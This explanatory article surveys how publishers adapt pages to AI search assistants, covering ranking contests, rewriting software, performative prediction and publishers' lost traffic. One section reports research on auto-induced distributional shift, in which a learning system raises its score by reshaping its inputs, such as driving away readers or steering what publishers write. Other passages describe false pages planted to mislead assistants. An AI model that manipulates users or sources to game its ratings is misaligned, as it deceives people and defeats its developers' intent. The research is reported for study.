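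Assistants did not start this practice. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described companies using AI-written posts and purchased accounts in 2024 to rank higher on Google. Part of the recent rise in complaints may come from greater awareness of the practice. Zhang and colleagues say that after an early version of their paper on such manipulation became public, several communities reported being targeted and changed their moderation.

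### False pages

The best-documented false pages come from people testing the assistants. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, published an invented claim about himself on his personal website. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. Futurism reported that Claude did not present the claim as true.

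Little else had been written about Germain's subject, which probably made the assistants easier to fool. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes a similar test in which researchers posted about a concept they had made up, and four AI search tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly failed. Publishers of false claims may therefore find it easiest to target subjects that hardly anyone has written about, such as a new supplement or a small company.

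### Writing to be in the training data

Some people write for future models instead of today's search results. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues in *Writing Online* that people who don't write are erasing their values, preferences and knowledge from the language models of the future. Gwern uploads code with detailed explanations and examples so that later models will be more useful for that kind of work, and would pay to make sure the essays are included in training data. Gwern suggests that early texts could matter most if later models learn from material that earlier models produced. The argument also appeared on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, in *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (August 2024).

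The blogger Scott Alexander is more doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* considers three reasons to write for AI systems, which are to teach them what you know, to persuade them of what you believe, and to leave enough information for a future AI to simulate you. Persuasion might fail because companies train models further after training them on web text. Alexander expects companies to train models to be neutral on religion, for example, whatever the web text contains. Without that further training, one essay would have little effect among so many religious texts, and the advantage would go to anyone willing to publish thousands.

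Goedecke, a software writer, accepts only the first reason. He hopes models will pass his ideas on to human readers, and says he wrote so much that year partly because he wanted an early place in the training data.

These writers have even less feedback than Ines. In *Where should one post to get into the training data*, a post on an internet forum, someone asks whether linking to a blog more often or explicitly inviting crawlers would help. One answer recommends Markdown because language models tend to write in it. That is a weak reason, since a model's output format doesn't show which format its developer collected. All these motives are self-reported by a few people with a strong interest in AI, so we can't use them to estimate how common such writing is.

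### When software does the rewriting

People already write very little of *Time*'s advertisements for agents. Mobian's software turns a client's brief into questions and answers and produces a PDF for people to review. Once the client approves it, Mobian asks AI search engines the same questions and tracks how visible, favourable and accurate the answers are.

When Ines cut the story about her kitchen, she knew what her readers were losing. Someone who only approves a finished draft can check its claims, but may never learn what a human writer would have included. Checking also becomes harder as the drafts multiply, and a hurried reviewer could miss invented figures like those in the product descriptions that Kong and colleagues tested.

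Rewriting software can also learn from results. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, started from the finding that the usual rewriting strategies failed on nearly half of the test cases. They built a system that develops new ones:

1. A small language model, called the critic, learns to predict how much a strategy will change a page's visibility. Its training examples give the visibility after a rewrite minus the visibility before it.
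2. Another model writes variations of existing strategies by changing their goals, constraints, reasoning steps, layout or tone. The critic discards weak ones, and the AI search engine tests some of the rest.
3. The system stores successful strategies of different kinds, such as an assertive tone combined with a list, and uses the test results to retrain the critic.
4. For a new page, the critic chooses a series of strategies, and a language model carries them out.

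The system kept 98.1% of its performance when it used only 41.2% of the feedback from the search engine, so publishers could adapt without constantly querying an assistant. But the critic only approximates the assistant, and its mistakes would carry over into the rewritten pages, much as a consultant's mistaken beliefs do now. Like most earlier tests of rewriting, these experiments used pages that had already reached the model.

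Human writers disagree about what makes assistants choose a source, so their pages stay somewhat different. Software that optimizes for the same measure may remove some of that variety. In *E-GEO* (2025), a study of product descriptions, an automatic optimizer clearly beat fifteen hand-written rules, and its searches converged on a shared strategy. Convergence isn't inevitable, since Yuan and colleagues' system deliberately keeps different strategies, but a publisher who cares only about citations has no reason to preserve variety.

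Automatic optimizers may also respond faster when an assistant changes, because nobody has to read a dashboard, write a new checklist or persuade a copywriter. *E-GEO* reports that adding a short instruction to flag questionable content made manipulation counterproductive, and the optimizer moved towards more honest prose.

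## Does a ranking change what people write, or only which pages are seen?

Studies of live search results, such as Bevendorff and colleagues' study of product reviews, can't separate a change in what people write from a change in which pages the search engine shows. Since 2017, a group at the Technion, a university in Haifa, has published several studies that can separate the two, using contests in which students act as publishers. The researchers control the ranking and keep every text the students write in response, including those ranked last.

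### When is an edit worth making?

A publisher gains from an edit if the extra visibility is worth more than the edit costs. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) generalizes this into a model of people who respond to a rule by changing what it measures. In the paper's example, the number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books and leave them unread.

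In the model, a person who now has features x chooses new features x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the reward for the new version and c(x, x′) is the cost of getting there from x. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected applicant gains 2 by getting in. The applicant makes the cheapest change that leads to acceptance if it costs less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing.

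For a web page, the reward can be money. Suppose Ines expects her kettle review to earn $400 over the next year if she leaves it unchanged. With a noise table it would earn $550, but adding the table would cost her $100 in time. A complete rewrite in the style of the most-cited review would earn $700 but cost $450. After costs, she would have $400 from leaving the review alone, $450 from adding the table or $250 from the rewrite, so she adds the table. If a language model can do the rewrite for $50, the rewrite leaves her with $650 and becomes the best choice, even though the assistant chooses sources the same way as before. But if the rewrite would remove her kitchen stories and she would pay $250 to keep them, it is worth only $400 to her, and adding the table is again the best choice.

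This calculation assumes that Ines knows how the assistant would respond to each version. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) criticises the standard model for making the same assumption, and cites an experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which people put effort into changes in the wrong direction. Publishers have to guess what will be rewarded, and their best clue is usually the page that is already most successful.

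### Why losers copy the winner

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) showed why copying can be a sensible response to a hidden rule. Suppose Ines's review has 1,000 words and the top-ranked one has 600. She assumes there is an ideal length, though she doesn't know it, and that reviews score worse the further they are from it in either direction. The ideal must then be below 1,000 words, or her review would have beaten the shorter one. Shortening her review might therefore help, but each cut takes work and removes something she wanted to say. So she moves towards 600 words without going past it, while the winner has no reason to change anything.

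Raifer and colleagues proved a general version of this. They assumed that each publisher tries to minimise regret, meaning the most by which her choice could fall short of the best one she could have made had she known the ranking rule. If all publishers do so, there is an equilibrium in which the losers of each round move closer to the last winner. Real ranking systems combine many features and needn't have a single ideal value for any of them, but the argument only requires publishers to believe that such values exist.

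The researchers then ran contests with 52 students in a course about search technology. Five or six students competed for each of 31 queries, such as "used car parts", over eight rounds. They wrote texts of up to 150 words and earned course credit for ranking well. After each round they saw everyone's text and the ranking, but not the rule that produced it.

Texts that had lost at least four times in a row before winning gradually became more like the winners. Those that started with fewer query words than the winner added some, and those with a more varied vocabulary became less varied. The winning texts changed little on these measures, even though different students had often written them. Copying the winner also seemed to help. A statistical model with no information about the ranking rule used how each losing text had changed relative to the last winner to predict whether it would win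 the next round. The model was right for 88% of texts, compared with 75% for a forecast that they would all lose again.

The share of relevant texts generally fell during the contest, but competition may not be the main reason. From the second round, the researchers advised students to move away from their starting example and rewarded them for doing so. Some students responded by adding irrelevant material. The effect of stronger incentives is a little clearer. Many students had stopped editing by the middle of the contest, so the researchers raised the bonus for high ranks in round five. Keyword stuffing then gradually increased.

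These results can't fully separate copying from learning, because the students' texts would also have converged if every student had independently worked out what the ranking system rewarded. Separating the two requires showing students a top-ranked text that the system would not have ranked first.

### Planting a winner

In *Driving the Herd*, Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2021) put their own pages at the top of the ranking, whatever score the ranking system gave them. One hundred students took part in 240 contests of five rounds each, again with texts of up to 150 words and bonuses to their course grades based on rank. In each contest, two students competed against each other and against texts from the 2017 contests, replayed round by round. The students didn't know that these texts were replayed. In 30 control contests, the researchers did not change the ranking.

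The contests covered 30 queries, and each query came with the same starting text in every condition. For the query "barbados", the task was to find information about the island's history. The researchers planted pages with four different targets:

| Target | Page planted at the top for "barbados" | Change in the students' texts |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-topic | The island's flag, or in a separate contest its tourist attractions | Became more like the planted page |
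| Irrelevance | Two pirates of the Caribbean | Became much less relevant |
| Shorter texts | Two sentences about the island's rock and size | Became much shorter, until round four |
| Fewer query words | An article that calls the island "Bimshire" | Lost query words, then regained some at the end |

All four changes differed significantly from those in the control contests. Goren and colleagues measured all the live students' texts, not just the high-ranking ones, so the ranking can't have produced these differences merely by selecting which texts to show.

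In 60 of the sub-topic contests, the researchers planted a page. In another 60, they planted nothing but secretly changed the ranking rule to favour texts whose vocabulary resembled that of documents about the sub-topic. The students' vocabulary moved towards the sub-topic in both kinds of contest, somewhat more strongly under the secret rule. But human annotators found the texts significantly more relevant to the chosen sub-topic than to the other one only in the contests with a planted page. Writers may learn what to write about from an example at the top, but respond to a hidden preference for certain words by adding little more than those words.

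As a side effect, the planted pages about sub-topics made the texts substantially less relevant to the original topic over the first three rounds, and relevance only partly recovered afterwards. For example, a reader looking for the history of Barbados would have found less of it after the students had copied a page about the flag. Under the secret rule, relevance ended almost where it had begun.

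The fall in relevance was sharpest when the planted page was irrelevant. In the control contests and in those about length and query words, relevance went up and down but ended close to where it had started. The students' texts also got shorter in the contests with irrelevant pages, which happened to be a little shorter than the starting texts (119 words on average against 133). In the contests about length, the planted pages averaged 30 words and the students' texts shrank far more. The students seem to have copied several features of the winner without knowing which of them mattered.

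The most surprising result is that the students removed query words from their pages when the top-ranked page had none, even though they knew that search engines look for them. In the other contests without a planted sub-topic, they used more query words as the rounds went on. Economists call it herding when people set aside what they know and follow others, as when diners choose a crowded restaurant over one that a friend recommended. Publishers herd when they copy whatever ranks first because they can't see the ranking rule.

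The students eventually began to move away from the planted pages. They started using query words again in the last round or two, and their texts became slightly longer in round five. The actual ranking system rewarded query words and didn't particularly favour short texts, so some students who had copied the planted page had probably dropped in the ranking. Goren and colleagues suggest that students also noticed that nothing they wrote could displace the page at the top. Herding on a false signal can therefore weaken when people get quick, clear feedback.

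A search company has no obvious reason to plant pages, but an accidental bias in its ranking could have a similar effect. Goren and colleagues also warn that a publisher who gets a page to the top could influence what competitors write. Because publishers respond to rankings, a ranking that is best for today's pages may not be best for readers in the long run. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that ranking pages by their probability of relevance, the principle behind most search methods, can be suboptimal once authors respond to it.

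### Competing for several queries at once

When publishers compete for a single query, copying can end once every page resembles the winner. But a kettle review usually has to do well in several searches, and then the editing may never stop. *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) analysed publishers who know the ranking rule and want to come first for as many queries as possible. Each publisher divides the text of one page among the queries, and a page scores best for a query when it devotes an ideal share of its text, p, to that query.

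The publishers are in equilibrium if none of them can gain by editing alone. With n publishers and a larger number of queries, m, an equilibrium exists only if

p ≤ 1 ÷ (2m/n − 1, rounded up to a whole number)

With two publishers and three queries, an equilibrium exists only if the ideal share is at most one half. With ten queries the limit falls to one ninth, so a page would need to be ideal for nine queries at once. If there are at least as many publishers as queries, an equilibrium always exists, because publishers can specialise.

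Publishers who take turns making their best edit may never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists. In an example adapted from the paper, Ines and a rival divide their text among noise, price and size, and the ideal share is 50%.

| Step | Ines (noise, price, size) | Rival (noise, price, size) | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30%, 40%, 0% | 20%, 30%, 50% | Ines for noise and price, the rival for size |
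| The rival edits | 30%, 40%, 0% | 40%, 50%, 10% | The rival for all three |
| Ines edits | 50%, 30%, 20% | 40%, 50%, 10% | Ines for noise and size, the rival for price |
| The rival edits | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0%, 40%, 30% | The rival for price and size, Ines for noise |

The last row matches the first, except that Ines and the rival have swapped places, and so have noise and size. Ines can now take all three queries, just as the rival did in the first edit, and the cycle continues. Each publisher gains from every edit it makes, but readers may get nothing from the rewriting.

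The researchers also had 84 students compete for several queries at once. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, each student wrote texts for three related queries at a time over ten rounds, competing against other students and bots that used GPT-3.5. Losing texts again became more like winning ones. This time the winning texts kept changing too, as the theory would suggest, perhaps because a student who came first for one query was still trying to win the other two. The texts also became longer and more varied, whereas in the 2017 contests they had become more repetitive. More than 97% of the texts were relevant according to at least two of three annotators, so competition doesn't always make writing less relevant.

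Some of the students could use AI tools. Their texts were less similar to the previous winners than the texts of students who had to write without help, but they still copied. Of 44 prompts students shared with the researchers, 24 included at least one winning text from the previous round.

AI assistants may make a stable outcome harder to reach, because they can turn one question into several searches, worded differently each time. But a popular subject such as kettles has many publishers, and according to the theorem they can then reach a stable outcome by specializing. Instability seems more likely for niche subjects, where a few publishers try to cover everything.

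Citations in AI answers can also cause instability. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, modelled publishers who value citations but lose something by departing from their original text. The answer they try to match is partly an average of the retrieved pages, so it changes whenever one of those pages does. In simulations with five publishers, a rule that gave all the credit to the page closest to the answer hardly ever led to a stable outcome. Rules that shared the credit more gradually reliably led to stable outcomes if the answer drew on every page, but less often if it drew on only the closest few, as real assistants do.

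An unstable outcome isn't necessarily worse for readers. In most of these simulations, giving all the credit to one page produced more relevant answers and citations than sharing it, but publishers had to make more drastic edits. The simulations represent pages as points in a mathematical space, so they can't show whether the edited texts would be good to read. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that ranking for variety doesn't guarantee stability either.

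### How different is the web from a classroom?

The contests probably exaggerate how readily people give up what they wanted to say. The students had no customers or reputation to lose, and Raifer and colleagues told their students that the texts didn't have to be relevant. A kettle shop that copied an irrelevant page might rank higher for a while, but it would sell fewer kettles. The sharp drop in relevance after Goren and colleagues planted irrelevant pages is therefore the result least likely to be as large outside the contests.

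Short texts also make the effect look too large. A student can rewrite 150 words in a few minutes, while Ines would have to change a whole site and perhaps test her kettles again. The students could also copy everything the ranking system measured, but rank on the web also depends on a site's age and links, which Ines can't copy. All the students were competing for rank, on queries the researchers had mostly chosen for their commercial appeal, whereas plenty of people publish recipes or family histories without checking where they rank.

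The students also had unusually good feedback, because they saw every competitor's text and the complete ranking after each round. Ines sees only the pages an assistant cites, and these vary even when the question stays the same. With feedback like hers, herding would probably be slower, and different publishers might follow different winners. But a mistaken belief could also last longer, because publishers wouldn't find out within five rounds that copying had failed.

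Other features of the contests make the effect look smaller than it is. Students competed for a fraction of a course point, a weaker incentive than a company's income, and some lost interest until the bonus went up. The contests lasted five to ten rounds, while publishers have years to adapt. Companies can also pay for visibility trackers and rewriting software, which reduce the work each edit takes. The contests also couldn't show the effect of publishers going out of business.

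Goren and colleagues' contests probably also produced less copying than the web would, because they had so few live competitors. The replayed texts couldn't respond to the planted page, so at most two people could copy it. On the web, each publisher who copies a winner gives the others another example to copy. Copying isn't limited to contests with so few live competitors, though, since Raifer and colleagues had already found it among five or six live students.

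The effect also doesn't depend on an old ranking system. Raifer and colleagues and Goren and colleagues ranked texts mainly by features such as word counts. *Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) used a modern system that compares the meanings of queries and texts, with 40 students and four live competitors per contest. The students still copied the winners, though less when the ranking also rewarded variety. It is hard to say whether the older systems made the effect look larger or smaller, because the students couldn't see the ranking rule with either kind of system and had to infer it from the winning texts.

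A bigger difference is that the students competed for places in a ranked list, while an assistant writes an answer and may cite several pages. The top entry in a list is the obvious one to copy. If an assistant cites four kettle reviews, Ines has to choose one to follow or look for something they have in common, as she did when she noticed the tables.

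## What happens when many publishers adapt for a long time?

The student contests lasted ten rounds at most. On the web, publishers can adapt for years. Developers also train new versions of their assistants on the changed pages, which gives publishers something new to adapt to. Some publishers may decide that assistants bring them too little and close their sites. AI search is only a few years old, so most of what we know about its long-run effects comes from mathematical models and simulations.

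### When a model changes the data it learns from

Suppose a developer trains a model to predict which kettle reviews people will find useful, and an assistant uses the predictions to choose its sources. If the model gives higher scores to reviews with tables of noise measurements, publishers add these tables to poor reviews too, and the predictions get worse. The developer retrains the model on newer reviews, and publishers adapt again.

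Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this cycle settles down. A prediction is performative if it affects the thing it predicts. The researchers write θ (theta) for a model and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once that model is in use. In the kettle example, D(θ) consists of the reviews that exist after publishers have adapted to model θ, together with readers' reactions to them. Retraining picks the model that would have made the smallest errors on the data its predecessor produced:

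next θ = the model with the smallest average error on D(current θ)

A model is stable if retraining produces the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is measured on the data it would produce.

A forecast can be stable without having the smallest possible error. In an example adapted from the paper, a coin lands heads 60% of the time when a forecaster predicts 50%, and each further percentage point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true chance. The forecaster sees 60% heads and predicts 60% next time, which raises the chance to 63%. Predicting 63% raises it to 63.9%, and so on until the forecast matches the true chance at about 64.3% and stops changing. But a forecast of 75% would have a slightly smaller squared error (0.225 instead of 0.230), although the coin would land heads only 67.5% of the time, because the exaggerated forecast makes the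 coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Retraining doesn't find this forecast because it only compares forecasts on tosses that have already happened.

Even a model that predicts optimally may not help readers. For example, a stable model of kettle reviews might ignore tables because every review has one. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's predictions can match, on average, the outcomes they cause and still have the largest error of any model under consideration.

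Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

Here ε (epsilon) measures how far the data move when the model changes a little, γ (gamma) measures how steeply the error rises around the best model, and β (beta) measures how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Roughly, the publishers' reaction has to be weak compared with how clearly the data favour one model. If it is weak, the stable model is also close to the optimal one.

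If publishers react strongly or suddenly, retraining may never produce a stable model. In the paper's extreme case, every outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than one half and 0 when it predicts more, so each retraining switches the model's prediction between 1 and 0. An assistant might similarly favour tables until most of them are fake, avoid them until only careful testers still make them, and then favour them again.

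Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong reactions. People watch an online video partly because it is good and partly because the platform expected them to watch it and put it at the top. Hardt writes this as

outcome = a × quality + b × prediction

If b is greater than 1, plain retraining makes the predictions grow without limit. The remedy is a penalty, d, on large predictions, which changes the update to

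next prediction = (a × quality + b × current prediction) ÷ (1 + d)

With a = 1, b = 2 and d = 4, the gap between each prediction and its final value shrinks to two-fifths of its size with each update, and the predictions settle at one-third of the true quality. They still rank the videos correctly, even though the platform's influence is twice as strong as that of quality.

This result depends on the prediction influencing every item equally. Hardt shows that if some videos gain more than others from being at the top, the final predictions are no longer proportional to quality. The basic version also assumes that a given set of features always indicates the same quality, but that link changes when publishers copy decibel figures from a manufacturer. Hardt also covers the case where the link changes over time. With a large enough penalty, the influence of the starting point still fades with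 retraining, but the predictions may not settle.

### Could training reward an assistant for changing the web?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that might raise their scores by changing what they predict, as the forecaster who says 75% does by changing the coin. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. If developers score a news recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by learning what its readers like. It can also do so by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which the developers don't want.

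Whether a system learns the unwanted method depends on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the system does not act on it. A recommender that learns from one click at a time cannot learn how the article it chooses today affects next month's readers. Training can lead the system to act on the incentive if it also selects for results over a longer period.

The researchers tested this with a very small prediction task, in which a deliberately bad guess about one number made another number easier to predict in the next round. Systems with ordinary training almost never made the bad guess. The researchers added an outer loop that trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large groups, the systems often learned to make the bad guess. In a simulated news service, the recommender became accurate sooner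 with the outer loop, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further.

Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise wherever training uses human feedback, because a system could improve its ratings by changing what people want. An assistant trained on users' ratings could also benefit from changing what publishers write. Suppose its answers get better ratings when it draws on reviews that put the verdict first, because those are easier to summarise correctly. Citing these reviews encourages publishers to write more of them, and the assistant's later answers then get better ratings.

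Ordinary training probably hides this incentive. People rate an answer within minutes, but publishers take weeks to respond, so the rating can't reflect how the citation changed the web. Comparing whole versions of an assistant over many months and keeping the one with the best ratings could reveal the incentive. Running the versions at the same time would weaken the effect, because all of them would benefit from the easier reviews, no matter which one encouraged publishers to write them. Comparing this year's version with last year's would not have this safeguard.

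Krueger and colleagues tried a similar safeguard, moving each system between copies of its environment so that another system inherited the effects of its behaviour. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated news service. All the experiments used simple models in artificial settings, so they don't show whether any commercial assistant has learned to change its sources in this way.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting

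Publishers can change the web even if the assistant itself never changes. In August 2026, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated this with pages from the collection that Puerto and colleagues had used to test single edits. They took 20 questions in each of six domains, with five to ten pages per question, and repeated four steps for 20 rounds:

1. **Rank.** Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages for each question five times, in a different starting order each time, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
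2. **Find the winners' features.** A program measured 25 features of every page, such as its length, its quotations and its similarity to the question. A statistical model picked the five that best distinguished the top tenth of pages from the rest. The winners' average for each feature became the target.
3. **Rewrite.** OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rewrote about 29% of the losing pages to bring them closer to the targets, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing. The winners stayed as they were.
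4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Rank was a reasonable substitute for citation. When the ranking model wrote answers with citations, a cited page outranked an uncited one in about 85% of comparisons.

The main measure was quality–ranking alignment, the correlation between a page's closeness to the winners' features and its judged quality. At 1, the pages most like the winners would always be the best, and at 0, closeness and quality would be unrelated. In the table, similarity means how alike the pages for the same question were, with a maximum of 1.

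| Domain | Alignment, start → end | Quality, start → end | Similarity, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web questions | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debates | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

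Alignment fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068 and a range of 0.018 to 0.107. Resembling the winners was a poor sign of a good page from the beginning, and it became a worse one. The decline was uneven. In news, alignment fell to 0.074 after ten rounds, rose to 0.191 after fifteen and ended at 0.060. If the simulation had stopped at round 15, news would have shown an increase.

Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with random targets to check whether any rewriting would have had this effect. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debates and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 when publishers copied the winners. This suggests that copying winners caused most of the fall in alignment. The comparison is weakest for debates, where alignment under random targets started at 0.009 and could hardly fall. The statistical model also used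 new features in each round, so part of any change in alignment may come from measuring different features.

Average quality rose in retail, barely changed in news and debates, and fell slightly in the other three domains, most of all in books, so the simulation doesn't show that the web gets worse. There was also little homogenization, although CHASE stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation". Pages became slightly more alike in five domains and slightly less alike in retail. The quality scores are approximate, since they had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings of three people who read 60 of the pages.

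Several features of the set-up make it hard to apply the result to the web. Nobody retrained the ranking model, even when its preferences became less useful. The simulated publishers knew exactly which features the winners shared, planned only for the next round and ignored what their rivals might do. Every page reached the ranking model every time, whereas real pages must first be found by a search. A page that never won was rewritten about six times, and no new publisher arrived or went out of business.

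### When publishers leave

Puerto and colleagues found that an edit helps a publisher less as more competitors adopt it, so some publishers may decide that adapting isn't worth the effort. Those publishers can block the assistants' crawlers, charge for access or stop writing.

*When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models what would then happen to the pages that crawlers can still read. Its central quantity is the extraction rate, e, the share of a page's value that assistants keep without sending a visitor in return. The rate is 0 for a traditional search engine that sends every reader to the source, and 1 if every reader is satisfied with the assistant's answer and nobody visits the source.

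A higher extraction rate first affects the average quality of the open pages, because publishers compare what they would earn with their sites open or closed:

income if open = r × (1 − e) × q

income if closed = w × q − k

In Peyronnet's worked example, the best publishers leave first as assistants keep more of the value. A publisher's quality, q, ranges from 0 to 1, and full search traffic would pay r = 1 per unit of quality. A publisher that closes earns w = 0.6 per unit from subscriptions, licences and loyal readers, minus a fixed cost of k = 0.3. If assistants keep a share e of the value, the best publisher (q = 1) earns 1 − e by staying open and 0.3 by closing, so it leaves once e exceeds 70%. A publisher of average quality (q = 0.5) would earn nothing by closing, so it always stays.

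Extraction also reduces the volume of open pages, because publishers with less income produce less. Finally, it shortens the useful life of what they produce. Peyronnet assumes that publishers switch from durable guides, which an assistant can easily summarise, to live data and other material that soon goes out of date.

The open web survives if new material makes up for what goes out of date. Applying Peyronnet's formulas to the example gives these results:

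| Extraction rate | Renewal rate | Value lost per period | Final volume (share of maximum) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 5% | 92% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 67% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 18% | 12% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 72% | 14.8% | 12.2% | 17% | 0.47 |
| 74% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 0% | – |

The final volume is 1 minus the ratio of the value lost to the renewal rate. It reaches zero at an extraction rate of about 73.8%, which Peyronnet calls the erosion threshold. Above that rate, the stock of open pages shrinks to zero. In this example, almost two-thirds of the volume disappears before any publisher closes its site, because lower income has already cut production.

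An assistant that takes its long-run supply of pages into account would stay below the threshold, since an empty web would leave it nothing to extract. In the example, a single assistant that plans for the long run would choose an extraction rate of about 54%. Competition raises the rate to 61.5% with two assistants, 69% with five and 72.4% with fifty. An assistant that sends more readers to publishers bears the whole loss from doing so, but shares the benefit of a healthier web with its competitors. Fishing fleets that share a fishing ground have the same problem.

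Short-sighted assistants can do more damage. In the example, a single assistant optimized only for today's answers would still stop at 70%, because its answers would get worse once the best publishers left. But with seven or more such assistants, each would do best by keeping everything, and the open web would disappear. Peyronnet notes that market concentration matters more than the number of companies when shares are unequal. Since ChatGPT and Gemini dominate the US market, the figures for two assistants may be a better guide than those for fifty.

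A company couldn't tell from current user satisfaction that its assistant's extraction rate was too high. Peyronnet assumes that when the supply of pages is fixed, people always prefer a direct answer to a visit, so a company that adjusts its assistant to current satisfaction would keep raising the rate. Yet the rate that serves those users best in the long run is no higher than the one a single far-sighted assistant would choose.

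### How realistic is the erosion model?

Peyronnet chose the example's numbers to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from real publishers, so the 73.8% threshold is not a forecast. The conclusion that the best publishers leave first also follows directly from the model's assumptions that subscriptions pay in proportion to quality and that closing costs everyone the same. Ines might test kettles more carefully than any magazine, but she can't sell many subscriptions to a site about kettles. If only well-known publishers can afford to leave, the open web would lose them first, whether or not they are its best writers.

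In the model, an open publisher's income also doesn't rise when its rivals leave, though on the web it probably would. If three of the four most-cited kettle reviewers blocked crawlers, assistants would need other sources, and Ines might get more citations and visitors. That would give the remaining publishers a reason to stay.

The model leaves out people who write for reasons other than money, such as Wikipedia's volunteers, and companies that profit from a recommendation even if nobody visits their site, such as kettle manufacturers. If independent reviewers stop publishing and manufacturers continue, assistants could have as many pages about kettles as before, but more of them would be advertising. Peyronnet also cites a more hopeful model by J. S. Gans, in which AI takes over the easy tasks and training it on people's contributions can raise the overall quality of those contributions.

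### Seven proposed remedies

Peyronnet proposes seven ways to keep publishers on the open web. An assistant's developer could adopt two of them on its own. The first is to guarantee a minimum amount of outgoing traffic and publish the ratio of pages crawled to visits returned. The second is to answer the question but leave the full data on the source's page, so that people have a reason to click.

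Three others involve payment. Assistants could pay for each crawl, buy licences whose price depends on how much new material a publisher produces, or divide a small payment for every answer among its sources. To divide the payment, Peyronnet suggests the Shapley value, a method from game theory that pays each source its average contribution across all possible combinations of sources. The licences would directly fund the production of new material, which dries up in the model. Bad publishers can charge high prices too, so paying per crawl rewards quality only if the assistant can judge what a page is worth and refuses to pay more.

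The last two remedies need coordination. Publishers could bargain as a group, since losing Ines's site would hardly affect an assistant but losing ten thousand small sites would. Regulators could make a site's machine-readable terms legally binding, so that publishers could permit crawling in return for a citation or a fee. Without that option, making it easier to block crawlers would only make publishers leave sooner.

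Payment wouldn't remove the problem of competition, because each assistant could still take more than its share of a web that others were helping to fund. Guaranteed traffic would help, but an assistant that offered it alone would give something up. Peyronnet therefore sees payment and lower extraction as complementary.

### Have publishers lost readers?

Abu-Fadel reports that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a fall as in the year before. The figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures publishers' traffic.

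Publishers' total traffic has fallen less than their search traffic. *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that search supplied 21% of pageviews in the third quarter of 2025 and 12% a year later, while total traffic held up. A publisher that got 21% of its pageviews from search and lost 40% of those would lose about 8% of its total. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct visits and visits from privately shared links grew. In *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated*, Chartbeat reported that total pageviews across its network fell by about 6% in 2025, which it called normal variation.

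Large American news sites have done worse. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that visits to the top sites fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. This comparison exaggerates the decline because it starts in the month of a presidential election. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Press Gazette found a 37% drop across the 50 largest sites since July 2024. CNN's visits from search fell 61%.

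Over two years, search referrals fell 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Small publishers are also the least likely to have subscribers or a licensing deal to fall back on. ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled during 2025, but all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of pageviews, too little to make up for the lost search traffic.

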